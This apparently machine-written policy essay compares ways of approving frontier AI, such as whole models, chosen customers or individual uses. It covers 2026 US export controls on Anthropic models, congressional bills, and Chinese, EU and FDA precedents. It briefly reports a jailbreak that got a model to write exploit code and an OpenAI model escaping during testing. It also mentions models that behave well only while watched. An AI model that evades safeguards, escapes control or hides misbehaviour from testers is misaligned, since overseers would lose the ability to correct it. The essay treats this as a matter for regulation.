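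In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law on frontier AI with mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks thinks the large AI companies want too much regulation. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

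Sacks had objected to Amodei's first plan in September too. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported him saying that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability, not an approval process, should discipline them. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* also argued that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the November plan outside the company, although the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on the same day.

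In a post on X, Amodei responded to the general charge of capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. The heaviest duties do fall on large developers, but a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a transparency report. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long warned about small models, which people can download and change until few safeguards are left. Exempting small companies therefore addresses the charge of capture but sacrifices some safety.

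Other critics think Anthropic has too much say over its own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress had leaked and drawn a backlash from safety advocates, who called it weaker than the main bill already there. Anthropic said the bill's wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

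None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test yet, since Congress has not passed either plan and a rule that a company asks for can also be good for the public. Sacks's point about fixed costs is fairly weak against a law that covers only the leading labs, but much stronger against use-by-use approval, where a small business with one custom model would need its own file for each use.

### Testing the remedies

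Publishing the regulator's review files is the easiest remedy. The FDA released its statistician's dissent on aducanumab before its advisers voted, which helped them and later critics challenge the agency's view. Before deciding, an AI regulator could publish the evidence, its reviewers' disagreements and a log of every contact with the company. Some test questions would have to stay secret, or developers would train their models on them. Few people would read most of the files, but researchers could use AI to search them for unusual decisions, such as the sudden broadening of an approved use.

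Outside advisers help only if the regulator can't easily ignore them. A statute could let the head of the agency approve a use that most advisers opposed, but only with published reasons and an expiry date for the approval. The regulator would have to pick the advisers to avoid the problems with GRAS experts, whom companies choose. Finding independent advisers would be difficult because many AI researchers depend on companies for money or access to models. With 1,000 files a year, the advisers could review only the most dangerous uses and a random sample of the rest.

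A levy on AI companies' revenue, at a rate fixed by law, could fund the regulator. A company would pay the same however many applications for approval it made, and the regulator would have no reason to negotiate over deadlines with the companies it judges. Fixing the rate for ten years would also make it harder for politicians to threaten the budget, though Congress could still change the law.

Cooling-off periods would be harder to get right. US law already restricts former officials from lobbying their old agency, but they can often advise a company behind the scenes. A stricter rule would ban reviewers from working for two years at any company whose files they had handled. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so reviewers would soon have handled files from nearly all of them. The ban would then force them out of the field, which might deter good engineers from taking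 the job. It would be more sensible to limit the two-year ban to senior officials and have different people review a company's successive applications.

Courts review an approval decision only after the agency has made it, and only if someone with the right to sue does so. A company whose application fails will usually have that right and a good reason to use it, but people who think an approval was too lenient often lack the right. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's decisions on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors and groups who sued could not show that the decisions harmed them. An AI statute could let consumer groups object to an approval and appeal, as food law does for anyone adversely affected by a decision on an additive. American courts would still require the groups to show some harm.

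Courts can also make a bad approval harder to withdraw. After the FDA admitted that politics had influenced its clearance of the Menaflex knee implant, it reviewed the evidence again and withdrew the clearance. The product's new owner sued, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the FDA should have used a slower, formal procedure. A regulator that finds it approved an AI use under improper pressure needs a clear legal power to suspend the approval while it reviews the evidence again.

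## Approving whole models or chosen customers instead of uses

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market without a law written for the purpose. It used export controls, which exist to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. For eighteen days officials decided first whether anyone could use the models and later which organisations could, but they never approved a particular use.

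### The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order explicitly avoided licensing, which David Sacks had argued against. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

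Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

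An American law firm that used Fable to draft leases would have lost access to it because of a worry about hacking. Under approval by use, a regulator could in theory have suspended only the cybersecurity uses and let the firm keep drafting leases. But the jailbreak was a failure of the filters that separate one use from another. If those filters can't be trusted, switching off the whole model may be the only quick remedy.

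On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. According to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, the partners could also give access to employees who were not US citizens, while other companies still needed licences. Fable remained unavailable. OpenAI was meanwhile limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

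The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. It had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but stops more harmless coding requests than before.

### What officials approved and never explained

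The 26 June decision approved one model for named customers, and the 30 June decision allowed everyone to use both models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government was therefore describing its role as approval four weeks after an order that avoided such language.

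*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that the administration had not revealed how it chose the trusted partners. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". That could be a criterion, but Anthropic did not say who applied it or how. Many of the partners were already members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving security teams early access, so the government may have largely adopted Anthropic's customer list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

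A company that chooses the customers isn't necessarily more open about how it chooses them. During the June controls, some early users kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that certain US firms kept access while a European agency lost it, and that Anthropic had not detailed its criteria either.

The reason for the controls is also unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details. The official who spoke to Axios mentioned the jailbreak but also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gave a different reason, that a group linked to China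 had gained access to Mythos. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A better filter would address the jailbreak but wouldn't prevent a break-in, and hardening government systems mainly takes time. Since the department never published its reason, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic had fixed the problem by 30 June.

Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government never publicly answered Anthropic's finding that weaker models could produce the same exploit. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

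In the government's favour, it acted three days after release and could not have known at once how serious the jailbreak was. Emergency powers have to be used on incomplete evidence, but the government didn't have to leave its action unexplained for eighteen days. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent statute.

### The bills of late 2026

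Congress has several drafts of such a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the testing and what happens if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What stands between the model and release |
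|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A government licence |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards and a power to block |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | A power to block, without binding federal safety standards |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | Required assessments, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
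| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Nothing legally binding |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The bill is the closest of the three to drug approval, because a company would need permission even if the regulator had found nothing wrong. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A statute could at least require reasons and criteria, which were missing in June.

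Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the discussion draft that followed, the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could require human oversight of AI research, which would allow it to ban fully automated research. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start only after 18 months. If companies keep releasing four versions a year, about six would come out before then.

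The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, was meant to provide federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, called it "still a visibility bill at heart", built on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with an emergency power added. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised that version for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork". The revised bill, like its two rivals, would not override stronger state laws.

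Senate negotiators were working on another version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let a company challenge a block in federal court. The main dispute was over who should run the safety tests.

Independent verifiers would spare the government from hiring all the testers, but food companies' expert panels show that judges can be less independent when the company being judged picks them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different framework, notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. A rough calculation supports this. If each of five labs submitted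 four models a year, and each model took 10,000 hours, or twenty times as long as a file in the earlier estimates, the total would be 200,000 hours a year.

5 labs × 4 models × 10,000 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 111 full-time reviewers

This is far fewer than the 22,200 needed to review 2,000 activities for every version of ten models, but it provides much less information about any one activity.

Dario Amodei's November plan would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, so that people could study the model first. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause. If a company takes six months to get from one such model to the next and can't do other useful work during the wait, the gap would grow to eight or nine months. That delay is modest by the standards of drug regulation, and it might still be too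 short for people to notice a model that behaves well only while they are watching.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much less demanding and gives nobody the power to refuse a model. A White House task force has given the six companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies' commitment is not legally binding, so the accord could start quickly. It may also produce auditors who could work under a later statute.

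### The "Certified Safe" schematic

None of this settles how a regulator would take one model through approval. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a procedure for the largest AI projects, with two points at which the regulator can say no:

1. The regulator filters out projects that are clearly too small or too weak to be dangerous.
2. A developer with a large project applies before training begins. It may not start large-scale training without approval.
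3. The regulator continues its scrutiny while the developer trains the model.
4. The developer and regulator run experiments on the trained model, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow deployment.
5. After deployment, monitoring continues in case the model turns out to be more dangerous than the experiments suggested.

Approval before training is the main difference from drug regulation, and it comes before there is a model to steal. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the regulator has to judge the training plan, the developer's security and perhaps earlier, smaller models, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

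Salvador lists five difficulties: companies deploying without permission, deciding what counts as ready, running reliable experiments, excluding safe models early enough, and keeping the burden down. Testing before release can also miss flaws, as the June events showed. By Anthropic's count, the government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release, and the jailbreak still appeared within three days. The procedure therefore depends heavily on its last step, and on the regulator having graded responses short of a recall.

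A system that approves whole models would have to define "the model." Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but a safety case for Fable depends on its filters. A sensible approval would cover both the weights and the safeguards, and would require a new decision if the company removed the safeguards.

### Security assessments and filings in China

China already reviews generative AI before public release. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a public service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The law calls this a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because officials test the service and the company waits for a filing number before launching.

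China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Companies that build an application on a model with a filing can use a simpler local registration, and about 300 had done so by then. China thus reviews the model once and requires less of the businesses that build on it. At this pace, approval before release can handle hundreds of services a year.

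Much of the review concerns political and other prohibited content. The Chinese standard requires developers to check their training data and maintain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. Testing for wrongful refusals is a good idea that other regulators could copy. But a 95 percent refusal rate is weak protection against a determined person. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is

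1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The measures also exclude research and internal use of a model that a company doesn't offer to the public, so the company wouldn't have to file a model that was dangerous even inside the laboratory.

### Three different risks

Whether a regulator should approve models, customers or uses depends on which danger it is trying to prevent. The table compares how well each approach works against a model that is dangerous before release, a customer who misuses a model, and an honest mistake in a sensitive job.

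| Risk | Approving the model | Approving the customer | Approving the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger before release | Can stop training or internal use if the review starts early | No effect before there are customers | No effect, unless the law counts the developer's own work as a use |
| Misuse by a customer | Can require safeguards for everyone | Excludes most would-be criminals, but not rogue staff | Forbids misuse, but needs filters to stop it |
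| Mistake in a sensitive job | Tests general ability | Can select competent customers | Tests the model on that job |

Customer approval works best against misuse because it reduces the number of people with access. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a strong hacking model. Among 100 million public users, that is 10,000 people. If 100 approved organisations each give the model to 1,000 employees, that is 10 people, before the employers do any checks. But a criminal could still steal an employee's password, and small organisations that need protection may never get onto the list. Customer approval also does less to prevent mistakes, since a trusted hospital can make as many errors as an untrusted one when it uses a model for discharge letters.

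For those mistakes, approval by use is clearly better. A regulator can test whether the letters omit important facts, whether doctors notice, and whether newborns fare differently from adults. The hospital would learn little about any of this from a licence for the whole model.

Approval by use could also cover what a developer does with a model inside its own laboratory. A statute could treat "helping to build the next model" as a use and require permission for it. Amodei's wait comes close to this, since it restricts one thing the developer may do with its own model. But the developer has to train and run the model before anyone can collect evidence for the first approval. The model could escape during testing, as OpenAI's model did in the Hugging Face incident, or thieves could copy its weights.

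Approval by use cannot remove these risks, however well the list is written. They require controls on training, security and testing itself. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a narrower control, an emergency off switch. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office points out that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down a system that humans no longer control. An off switch would help only while the model was still running on the company's computers.

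### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A regulator could combine rules for the most capable models with approval for a short list of uses, and allow all other uses. The EU AI Act has roughly this structure. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also puts duties on developers of general purpose models, with stricter ones for models that could pose systemic risks. Its high-risk list covers uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery can also be high-risk.

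The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general purpose models since August 2025. The Commission can enforce those duties from August 2026. After this year's postponement, the rules for the eight fields start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

Under this structure, the beekeeper can plan her inspections without asking anyone, while an employer scoring job applicants has to use a system that meets the rules. But the EU doesn't require a regulator's approval for most of the uses it lists. Providers generally check their own compliance and can decide that a listed system is exempt. An outside body has to check some biometric systems and some products.

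There is no evidence yet on whether the high-risk rules prevent harm, but they have been slow to prepare. The Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Even with a short list of uses, someone has to decide what good performance means for each one.

A list of this kind also goes out of date. The Commission can add uses within the eight fields if they are at least as dangerous as those already listed, but adding a dangerous use in any other field requires new legislation. A default ban would cover that use, but it would also block harmless new uses, which are far more common. I think the EU's default is better for most fields, provided the regulator can act quickly when a bad use appears.

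### Class approvals and the case of phenylephrine

The FDA's approach to over-the-counter drugs offers a way to cut the paperwork for AI uses that do need approval. In 1972 the agency faced a huge number of these drugs, many with the same few ingredients. It asked expert panels to review classes, such as antacids and cough medicines, instead of each product. The resulting rules, called monographs, set out the ingredients, doses and label text allowed in each class. A company whose product follows the monograph can sell it without filing its own application.

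The savings were enormous, but the FDA had to write a formal regulation for each class, and some of those regulations were still unfinished after more than forty years. In 2020, Congress replaced that procedure with a faster one and added industry fees.

A mistake in a class approval also affects every product in the class. A panel accepted phenylephrine as an oral decongestant in 1976. In 2023 the FDA's outside advisers agreed unanimously that swallowing the usual dose doesn't relieve a blocked nose, and in November 2024 the agency proposed to remove the ingredient. Americans spent about $1.8 billion on products containing it in 2022.

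An AI regulator could, for example, write a class approval for summaries of medical records that link each statement to its source and are checked by a doctor. Any model that passed the published tests could join the class. With 100 such classes, the regulator would maintain 100 rules instead of reviewing 1,000 files a year, though it would still have to inspect some products.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because two models that pass the same test can still fail in different ways. The class would have to be defined by performance and safeguards instead of ingredients. I would start with classes in which a competent person can easily spot a mistake before it does harm.

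### Notices that take effect unless someone objects

Another compromise is to let a company go ahead after a fixed period unless the regulator objects. American drug law worked this way before 1962, and the FDA still does this for substances in food packaging. A company sends the FDA a notice with its evidence 120 days before selling a new substance, and if the FDA doesn't object, the company may sell it for the stated use. Competitors who make the same substance need to send their own notice. This seems reasonable for packaging, where exposure is often small and the company has to supply its data at the start.

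The record for industrial chemicals is worse. Under a 1976 law, companies gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice of a new chemical and could usually proceed if the agency did not act. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to decide on every new chemical. From 2017 to 2022 the EPA met the 90-day deadline less than a tenth of the time.

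Changing the law doesn't remove the trade-off. Suppose companies send 100 notices a year, 10 of them for products the regulator ought to stop, and the regulator has the staff to examine 60. If products can go on sale unless the regulator objects, the other 40 are sold unexamined, and about 4 of them are bad. If every product needs explicit approval, those 4 stay off the market, but so do about 36 good ones, and the queue grows by 40 every year.

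The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same criticism of a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block the release, and the developer can go ahead when the deadline passes. Such a review is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every release. A company that expected the evaluators to be busy might submit several models at once.

For AI, what happens when the regulator misses its deadline should depend on the stakes. A missed deadline could mean approval for tools that arrange a school's timetable and refusal for those that recommend drug doses. The regulator should also be able to pause the deadline once if evidence is missing, giving written reasons, so that a company gains nothing by submitting an application with too little evidence.

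### Approvals that expire

Approvals with an end date make the company prove its case again, as the makers of smoke flavourings had to in Europe. European pesticide law has a longer record, and its end dates have sometimes slipped. A first approval for an active substance normally lasts up to ten years. If the regulators don't finish the renewal in time and the company isn't to blame, the Commission extends the old approval. The approval for glyphosate, a common weedkiller, was due to end in December 2022. The Commission extended it for a year while the review continued and then renewed it until December 2033. Other substances have had several extensions. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that officials may not grant extensions automatically.

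An expiry date therefore works only if extensions are hard to get. Shorter approvals also create more work. If the regulator has 1,000 approvals in force, one-year terms mean 1,000 renewals a year, while three-year terms mean about 333. But at the current pace of releases, a three-year approval would cover a dozen versions of a model. Alongside the standard tests on every version, the company could submit data from real use once a year for high-stakes jobs and less often for others.

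A sudden expiry could hurt patients if a hospital depended on the tool. The regulator might bar new sales but let existing customers keep using the tool for a few months. Staged authorisation for medical devices would similarly limit how far a product can spread before there is better evidence. Customers would have time to switch, and the company would lose money for every month it delayed the evidence.
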